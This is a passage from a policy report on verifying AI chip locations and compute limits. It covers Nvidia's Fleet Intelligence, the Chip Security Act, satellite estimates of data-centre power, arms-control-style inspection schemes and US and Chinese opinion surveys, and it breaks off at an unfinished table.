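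A verifier therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond, such as a deadline by which every delivered chip must answer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, acknowledge that timing checks show little while chips are being shipped or stored. They suggest running the checks continuously and sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. They also propose picking chips at random and asking the buyer to send them back at short notice. This would work for a boxed chip, but a data centre would have to take a working one out of service.

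### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a version of this system into Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that it markets to customers for managing their hardware. The tool is a software agent, a small program that runs in the background on a data centre's servers. It collects telemetry, the stream of readings that chips produce about their own operation, and gives the operator an overview of all its chips.

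News of the location feature came out in December 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, it would be an optional update that estimated a chip's position from delays in communication with Nvidia-run servers. It would use the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and support attestation.

The feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, which have more extensive attestation than their predecessors. Nvidia was looking for ways to support two older generations, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and Ampere (including the A100). Older chips matter for enforcement because many smuggled chips are Hoppers.

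Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia presented the tool in a May 2026 blog post as a way for customers to locate their chips worldwide, monitor the chips' health and verify their integrity cryptographically. The software is open source, so outsiders can examine its code.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional for them. Neoclouds are companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have and where those chips are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Neither Martin nor CBS News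 gives a deadline for the neoclouds to comply.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a useful start, but it is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. If all the monitored chips were Blackwells, they would provide only about 1% of the computing power of the world's AI chips, based on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. The companies that installed the tool while it was voluntary are probably among the least likely to smuggle chips.

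The new requirement should get some less willing operators to take part, because Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to those that do not. But this threat gives Nvidia hardly any leverage over a shell company that plans to place one order and vanish. The requirement also would not directly cover a private company or a university that buys servers for its own use. If chips in a neocloud stop responding, Nvidia will at least learn of the problem earlier than it would from a yearly visit.

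Nvidia runs the timing servers, so it would be checking sales it profits from. The checks would be more convincing if another party also ran timing servers and kept its own list of the chips that should respond. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit outside auditors, but no such scheme exists yet.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a supplier's policy into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in the House. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification, as Transformer notes.

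According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters also had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Eastland writes that the version congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 requires a mechanism for either tracking location or monitoring inventory.

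Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that the bill accepts site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade. If the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements alone, the law might change very little, since people who falsify export papers would probably sign a false declaration too.

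BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* therefore overstates the change when it describes the bill as a shift from licensing paperwork to trackers on the chips. Chipmakers could comply without adding any tracking hardware, and the licences would remain. Much will depend on the rules the Commerce Department writes afterwards.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, clearing it for a vote by the full House. Its supporters attached it to the defence bill instead of passing it separately. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already included it and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final text. According to Eastland's sources, he was the last lawmaker whose approval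 it needed, and negotiators had changed the bill very little.

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 4 December. Both chambers still had to vote on the final defence bill, and the president had to sign it. The Act's chances were good because Congress had passed a defence bill every year for decades, but lawmakers could still remove provisions before the vote.

### Cost, feasibility and back doors

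Chip companies have opposed the bill mainly on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical talks that they could of course do it, though they had never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

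Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation carries limited weight. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence, because a company that requires its customers to use location software can hardly claim that the technology is infeasible for modern chips in working data centres. The association's concern about scale is still reasonable, because nobody has published results from a large deployment that includes customers who want to cheat.

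In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues more broadly against the bill. He says that operators can route location messages through intermediaries or switch them off, that the system would expose sensitive locations to attackers, and that honest companies would bear the costs.

The argument about intermediaries works against simpler methods, such as looking up the internet address a chip appears to use. It is much weaker against a signed and timed reply, because an intermediary can't make a distant chip answer sooner. An operator can easily switch the system off, but then the chip stops replying and the operator has to explain why.

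Hoefer's argument about security is stronger. A database of the locations of hundreds of thousands of valuable chips would certainly attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. Its keepers could reduce the danger by storing only the country and the result of each check. TRT World reports that security specialists think location verification is possible without compromising the chips or customers' confidentiality.

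CSET found timing checks more cost-effective than inspections. Customers may accept them if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with operations in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips.

Chinese officials feared that location features could give the United States access to secure systems. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and raised the possibility of back doors, hidden ways into a device that bypass its owner's security. Nvidia denies that its chips contain back doors and says it does not want "kill switches", which would allow someone to disable a chip remotely.

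A location check only requires the chip to sign a number and return it. The chip need not accept any commands or reveal its user's data, but the owner may have no way to confirm that it can't do so. An open-source agent helps because the owner can read its code, but the firmware inside the chip usually remains closed. Chinese buyers would have to trust an American company that is subject to American law.

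American lawmakers have also given Beijing some grounds for concern. Shortly before the bill's introduction, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The Chip Security Act contains no such requirement, but Foster has since said he will propose next year that each advanced chip verify a licence before it connects. This would give whoever issued the licences power over the chips, which is close to what China says it fears.

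*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says that the bill explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. That answers the charge that the bill itself mandates a kill switch, but it does not stop a company from adding one voluntarily or a later law from requiring one.

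### Who is using the chip

Location verification can't identify a chip's user. A data centre in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer will return the signal as quickly as one that rents them to a Malaysian hospital. Attestation doesn't help either, because it identifies the hardware and its configuration, not the customer. Hoefer raised this objection in 2025, and it became more important when the November 2026 rule on remote access made the legality of some exports depend on who rents the chips.

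Telemetry might give some evidence of what chips are being used for. Training a large model can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, and a verifier might recognise that pattern. But a long scientific simulation could look much the same, and neither pattern would show who ordered the work.

Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as separate questions. They rate timing checks as highly effective for establishing location, but this is a judgement about potential, since no export-control agency uses them yet. They have less confidence in the available checks on users and uses, rating background checks on buyers as moderately effective and comparisons of a customer's declared use with its known business as weak.

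Their closest match for the remote-access rule is an audit of how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer. They also rate this audit moderately effective.

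## Finding data centres from outside and inspecting them by agreement

Timing checks cover only chips that are switched on and whose owners let them respond. A large data centre can be detected even if its operator doesn't cooperate, because it uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Analysts can use satellite images and local records to estimate how much computing equipment a building could run. But they can't see which chips are inside or who is using them, so a treaty limiting AI development would also need inspections.

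### What satellites and local records show

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* distinguishes these sites from factories and warehouses by a combination of three features: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators beside it, and a nearby substation connecting it to the grid. A warehouse of the same size is more likely to have only lorries and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

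Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, small enough to show when land was cleared. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm to count cooling fans, and a recent image can cost several thousand dollars.

They normally also need a tip about where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. The researchers recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, even a very large data centre may look too generic to identify without such a lead.

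In the United States, local records often provide details missing from the images. An air-quality permit lists a site's backup generators and their capacity, which often matches the site's peak demand. Power companies sometimes disclose how much they supply. In Memphis, the local utility published a map showing a planned 150-megawatt (MW) substation at Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Federation of American Scientists study inferred that another substation of similar size could supply the same amount. This fits the utility's statement that xAI had asked for a further 150 MW.

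Power contracts can be useful to a government with access to them. In Malaysia, data centres must declare their annual demand in their supply agreements, according to W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*. Suppliers sometimes reveal their customers too. One firm publicly discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and Epoch AI uses such statements.

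Thermal images from satellites might also show whether a finished building is running. In March 2026 the imaging company SatVu launched a satellite that takes such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for the same purpose, but a rival state is unlikely to let foreign drones fly over its data centres.

Images can also expose misleading announcements. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that it had completed the steel structures of its Ajman data centre. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and one from August shows part of the main building still without steelwork. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026. An analyst who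 relied on the original date would have counted the site's 100 MW more than a year too early.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI uses two main formulas to turn cooling equipment into a chip estimate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

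The researchers built a model to estimate a cooling unit's capacity from the size and number of its fans, using the rated capacity of hundreds of products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The second formula uses the power per chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Epoch AI uses a general multiplier of 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other IT equipment, which gives 1.22 kilowatts (kW) per chip. That multiplier comes from a newer Nvidia system, so it may be too low for the H100. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, and adding Epoch AI's 14% for other IT equipment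 gives about 1.45 kW per chip. Cooling and other building loads then add about 20% at companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 40% elsewhere.

| Peak demand of 100,000 H100s | At 1.22 kW per chip | At 1.45 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 122 MW | 145 MW |
| Whole site, with 20% added | 146 MW | 174 MW |
| Whole site, with 40% added | 171 MW | 203 MW |

Estimating the number of chips from a site's power use is less certain, because the analyst has to guess the chip model. With the 1.74 multiplier, 150 MW of IT power would support about 123,000 H100s or 86,000 B200s. The B200s would provide roughly 198,000 H100e of computing power, about 60% more than the H100s would from the same electricity.

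Epoch AI infers the chip model from what a site's owner was buying at the time. Its entry for the whole Omaha site, *Google Omaha*, uses a mix of four generations of Google's own chips to convert 237 MW of IT power into 199,000 H100e. This method works reasonably well when the owner's purchases are known. It works much less well for a Chinese company suspected of buying smuggled chips, because investigators are trying to find out which chips it has, and a cooling tower looks the same whether the heat comes from Nvidia chips or Huawei ones.

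Floor area is a worse guide to a data centre's power use than cooling is. Racks in traditional data centres draw 5 to 10 kW each, while those built for AI need 60 kW or more, according to ISIS Malaysia, a research institute. A hall with 1,000 racks might therefore use 5 MW or 60 MW. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned, but an analyst still has to estimate how much power each rack draws.

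### Accuracy and blind spots

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against a limited number of known sites. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. These results overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it partly on the same reference data. More cautiously, they expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an estimate of 150 MW would usually mean a true value between about 107 and 210 MW.

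Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

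On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. This figure is not a detection rate for secret data centres, because most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies announce projects and file permits. None of the accuracy checks Epoch AI describes involved an owner trying to hide a site.

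The simplest way to hide a large number of chips is to split them between many sites. If someone spread 100,000 H100s over 100 sites, each would hold 1,000 chips and need about 1.5 to 2 MW. A large office building can use that much power, and the servers could go into an existing one. The Federation of American Scientists' study concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may have no distinctive features. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre only if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart. It would therefore count the chips' locations as 100 minor sites, if it found them at all. The 758 H100s that bring a data centre to the threshold in the November 2026 rule need even less power, so satellites are of almost no use in enforcing it.

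Splitting the chips across sites slows the exchange of data between them during training. It also requires more power connections and more landlords and technicians, any of whom might reveal the sites.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data centre, their type or the power they use. They now look too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reasonably points out that massive chillers are hard to hide. Heim and Pilz were mostly right about chips, because analysts have to use another source to identify the chip model.

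### Malaysia's plan to compare chips with power use

Malaysia may soon collect some of the missing information from operators. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in a speech that a new law would make data centres report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they bring in, as reported in Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). He confirmed the disclosure requirement in a written reply quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The law is still only a plan, and the Digital Ministry expects to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it.

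Malaysia's trade ministry has required permits for exports of US-origin AI chips since July 2025, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025).

Comparing imports with electricity use could reveal some chips that left without a permit. Suppose an operator reports importing 10,000 H100s, which should need 15 to 20 MW at full load. If the meter shows 5 MW, many of the chips are probably idle, still in their boxes or gone, and the ministry has a good reason to send an inspector. A reading of 15 MW is much weaker evidence that the chips are there, because other servers could be using the electricity. According to Johari's written reply, operators will have to declare only chips under US export controls, so the ministry won't know how much power the rest are using.

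Tom's Hardware adds that chips don't always draw their rated power and concludes that a reliable check would need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips. Johari did not specify whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would visit.

On the day of his speech, Johari told reporters that people had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. Six days later he said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports by tenants and would need to see their shipping manifests, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless he meant that the re-exports he first described were legal. The proposed reports could at least help officials decide whose manifests to request.

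### What carries over from arms control

Malaysia can order companies on its territory to report, but rival states need a treaty to require declarations from each other and inspect each other's sites. Nuclear and missile agreements offer some useful precedents.

An AI treaty could copy the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's promise not to interfere with satellites. That treaty also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Similar terms could forbid a government to disguise cooling equipment, for example, while letting Amazon keep its ordinary buildings.

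Data centre inspections could also have a quota. The 1987 missile treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later. A quota limits the intrusion, but the host still has to prepare every site because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will pick. A quota would work for a few dozen large data centres, but not for chips scattered over thousands of ordinary buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, also checks their design during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could check data centres for hidden server halls in the same way.

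The biggest difference between AI chips and missiles is that the chips are legal goods with many civilian uses. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, so finding one afterwards would have been evidence of a breach. Finding an H100 would not by itself be evidence of one, because a hospital may use the same chip as a developer training a banned model. Inspectors would need to count the chips and establish what they were being used for. Chips are also much easier to move than missiles.

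Inspectors can check a large declared stock of chips by sampling a small part of it. If a country has declared a million chips and 1% of them are missing, inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The same 300 checks would be enough for ten million chips. Detecting a shortfall of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000. But sampling can't reveal chips that the country didn't declare.

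To make the list complete, inspectors would have to follow chips from the factory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips until the chips are destroyed at the end of their lives. Cameras that reveal tampering and serial numbers that are hard to fake could support the checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, reasoning that the chip supply chain is narrow and that improvements in distributed training may let many separate sites work as one.

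Chips already in use are a harder problem, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Manufacturers' records don't show who now owns the chips that smugglers have brought into China. A treaty would have to persuade Chinese owners to declare these chips, perhaps by promising not to prosecute their suppliers. For chips that China makes itself, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

### Six layers of verification

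Baker and colleagues published their study in July 2025 as a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, before formal peer review. They interviewed 18 experts and limited the study to AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. In their scheme, states declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for. Inspectors then have to answer four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
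- Did it comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do undeclared work?
- Does the state have other chips that it did not declare?

A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors are worst at answering, so inspectors need to answer all four well. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer every question.

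| Layer | What it could catch if the others failed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that does not match the chip's signed record of its code and data | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable; secure ones could mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
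| Power and other physical sensors | Chip time or electricity that declared work can't explain | Needs research and perhaps millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about, including a secret site | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Could start soon, but a good liar may succeed |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects, even without the host's consent | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

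The first three layers need extra help to find undeclared chips. For example, chips could need regular permission from inspectors to run, or inspectors could track every chip from the factory. Baker and colleagues, who include Heim, list satellite images among 15 supplementary methods rather than the six layers, because a state could put a data centre underwater or disguise it. But hiding one that way would involve specialist contractors, who might report it.

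In the sensor layer, trusted computers re-run random pieces of the declared work to check the claimed results, and power meters show how hard the chips have been running. If the chips used more time or electricity than the declared work needs, the operator may be hiding something.

But the difference has to be larger than the measurement error. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the audit were accurate to within 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, an operator could hide about 44 million of them, enough to train DeepSeek's V3 about 15 times. Baker and colleagues accept that such monitoring suits only agreements that can tolerate a fair amount of undeclared use.

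They call the six layers "largely independent", which is probably too generous. A government that limits a secret project to a small, closely watched team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and informants all at once. The three technical layers all depend on equipment that the host can't tamper with. If each layer had, say, a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch it 98% of the time. If the three personnel layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three technical ones, the chance would be only 75%.

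Whistleblower programmes are the most promising measure for the near term because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose that staff could see some of their employer's declarations and would meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting would not single anyone out. Staff could also report anonymously and receive rewards.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26%. Fear of punishment could make everyone less willing to report at the same time, and teams could shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

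### Verifying limits without revealing secrets

Baker and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that states could eventually verify what their rivals' chips are doing without learning what is in the rivals' models, data or code. Their plan for re-running work shows how this might be possible. The inspecting state supplies a small group of computers and guards them, so that it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the building around them and everything that leaves it, so its model and code can be run there with only a short result coming out.

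A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information. A model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters contains 800 billion bits, so nobody could copy it from a few thousand such results. Some results would still be sensitive, for example if they showed what a military model could do, but negotiators could agree on the tests in advance.

The equipment is harder to trust than the result, because inspectors' devices might contain hidden transmitters and the inspected state's chips might report false data. China already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain back doors, and the United States would hardly trust chips designed by Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of monitoring devices and taking random samples apart. They also report that existing hardware security has a poor record. Researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies in 2024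 alone.

The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential model testing with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. This is encouraging, but all three wanted the test to succeed. A state trying to cheat would have far more money and motivation to break the system.

Even a perfect system would require states to reveal some things, such as the locations of their large data centres, which are possible military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

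The claim is quite plausible for counting chips at declared sites, since inspectors need serial numbers and don't have to see any code. Checking what the chips computed remains a research goal. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

### MIRI's survey and draft treaty

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt development of AI much smarter than humans. They are less confident than Baker and colleagues that technology can protect secrets, and they rely more on physical access. Most methods they survey need years of research, but they argue that inspectors could often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras now, whereas remote location checks probably need chips that are harder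 to tamper with.

One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas for controlling how operators use chips is to limit the connections between the chips. Inspectors might divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. Each group could still run a finished model, because the text a model writes for its users takes up little bandwidth. Training a large model across many groups would be very inefficient, because the groups would have to exchange huge numerical updates. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, though inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody added a cable.

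They also warn that a state could spread a banned training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so even relatively small data centres might need monitoring.

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team turned such ideas into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit DeepSeek from training it again from scratch.

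Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would pass 10²² operations in about 18 days but need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore make it hard to break the outright ban in secret, but would not prevent smaller unapproved runs.

Sixteen H100s draw less than 25 kW, far too little for a satellite to detect. Scher and colleagues therefore propose combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites with the work of police and intelligence agencies. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the searches would affect universities and small companies as well as large developers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips.

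Baker and colleagues avoid most of this intrusion by covering only groups of thousands of chips. Their higher threshold could make it easier to train a model across many smaller groups that each fall below it, although they think whistleblowers and chip tracking could still detect this. How strict a treaty needs to be depends largely on how well such distributed training works and on how dangerous one thinks the resulting models would be.

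Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues warn that, in the longer term, better chips and algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips needed for any given violation. They doubt that verification could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely and see it mainly as a way to give states time to prepare defences.

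## Measuring public hostility with surveys

Researchers mostly use opinion surveys to measure public hostility toward a rival country's AI. American pollsters now ask fairly often about competition with China in AI. In China, neither of the two main survey series published a question about the American AI programme in its 2025 results, so researchers have to use general views of the United States as a proxy.

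### From answers to a percentage

A pollster first chooses the population whose opinion to measure, such as all adults or only registered voters, and then questions a sample of it. For a random sample, the pollster invites people at random, so statisticians can calculate the likely error. Many online surveys use quotas instead, which means the firm recruits volunteers until it has enough people of each sex, age group and region. A quota sample can match the census on all of these and still contain too many people who enjoy filling in surveys.

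The wording and format of a question can bias the answers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked about the chance that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to direct military conflict. The question assumed there was such a race, and the answer slider started at 0%, which may have lowered the answers. The order of the options also matters, because some people pick the first one that seems acceptable. When Pew Research Center (2026), an American research organisation, asked which country was more advanced in AI, it listed the United States first for some respondents and China first for others.

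Finally, the pollster weights the answers, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, but only 300 people in a sample of 1,000 are. If 33% of the under-50s and 54% of the older people think it very important to lead in AI, the unweighted figure is 48%. Counting each younger person as 1.67 people and each older one as 0.71 lowers it to 43.5%. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster can compare with a census or similar source.

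For a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. Weighting widens the margin because some people's answers count for more than others'. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. In the example above it is 1.19, so the 1,000 respondents give about as much precision as 840 unweighted ones. The margin covers only chance error, not errors from leading questions or untruthful answers.

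### Three majorities from the same people

A pollster might ask Americans these three questions:

- Is China's AI a threat to the United States?
- Should the United States race to stay ahead of China in AI?
- Should the United States cooperate with China on AI safety?

A respondent can say yes to all three questions without contradiction, since a government can race and cooperate at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while still building missiles. If 70% say yes to each question, at least 40% must want both to race and to cooperate, because the 30% who reject racing and the 30% who reject cooperation total at most 60%. By the same reasoning, at least 10% must say yes to all three.

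Real polls show the same overlap. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership. 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, so at least 59% must have held both views. Campaigners for faster development and campaigners for regulation could each cite a large majority from this survey.

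However, safety rules at home are a separate issue from cooperation with China. Gallup's question about partners covered only friendly countries, and 42% favoured working with a broad coalition of them.

When pollsters make people choose between policies, the result depends on the options offered. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* reports that in July 2025, 53% of 2,148 American adults preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 44% preferred limiting the growth of its power. Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports a version of the question with a third option, to cooperate when appropriate and limit China's power when appropriate. Sixty per cent of Americans chose it, while 18% chose cooperation alone and 18% chose limits alone.

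Stating a policy's trade-off changes the question again. In April 2026, Change Research made American voters choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China, and a majority chose the rules (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Most people who call American leadership important may therefore still be willing to give some of it up.

### American views of China's AI

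The most direct American survey question about a rival's AI comes from RAND, which polled 2,000 adults in spring 2025. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that respondents rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they would be "if China became the world leader in AI". Thirty-eight per cent chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. This measures concern about a possible future, which is quite different from hostility to China's current programme.

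Several pollsters have also asked about the importance of American leadership in AI. The most recent of the four polls is Pew's, which surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. American Compass, an advocacy group, asked about "winning the AI race".

| Pollster | Goal in the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | To be the world's leader in developing AI | Extremely or very important | 43% |
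| Pew Research Center | The same | At least somewhat important | 77% |
| RAND | To be the world leader in AI development and use | 6 or more out of 10 | 72% |
| RAND | The same | 8 or more out of 10 | 56% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | To have more advanced AI than other countries | Important | 79% |
| American Compass | To win the AI race | Very or somewhat important | 54% |

The shares range from 43% to 79%, and changes in opinion probably explain little of that spread. Moving the cut-off in Pew's answers adds 34 points. RAND calls its result a "resounding yes", but that depends on counting a 6 out of 10 as enthusiasm. The lower figure from American Compass may reflect its wording, since people can want their country to have good AI without thinking of it as a race.

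Many Americans are also unsure whether China or the United States is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% were unsure. Among Republicans, 54% called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. People aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

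The clearest figure on measures against China comes from the Chicago Council, which found in July 2025 that 68% of Americans supported banning US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. That question covered more than AI chips. American Compass asked about exports of advanced AI chips and found widespread opposition, but it campaigns on trade with China, so its poll deserves some extra caution.

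These figures also show that general attitudes are a poor guide to support for a particular measure. In the Chicago Council's survey, 50% called China's rise a critical threat and 44% wanted to limit its power, yet 68% backed the technology ban. Many people who favour friendly engagement must also want to withhold the technology.

People's attitudes toward China may be a better guide to their alarm about its AI than their attitudes toward AI. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. It concluded that the worry comes from views of China and not from fear of AI. This is plausible, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish causation.

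Gallup also asked whether foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, and 87% thought this at least somewhat likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). The question named no country, so it can't show how much of this fear concerns China. Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but the summary in *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) focuses on use, trust and training and has no newer figure on rivals.

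### Chinese views of the United States

Three recent survey projects cover mainland China. None of their published questions asks what people think of American AI developers or their models.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Attitude to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
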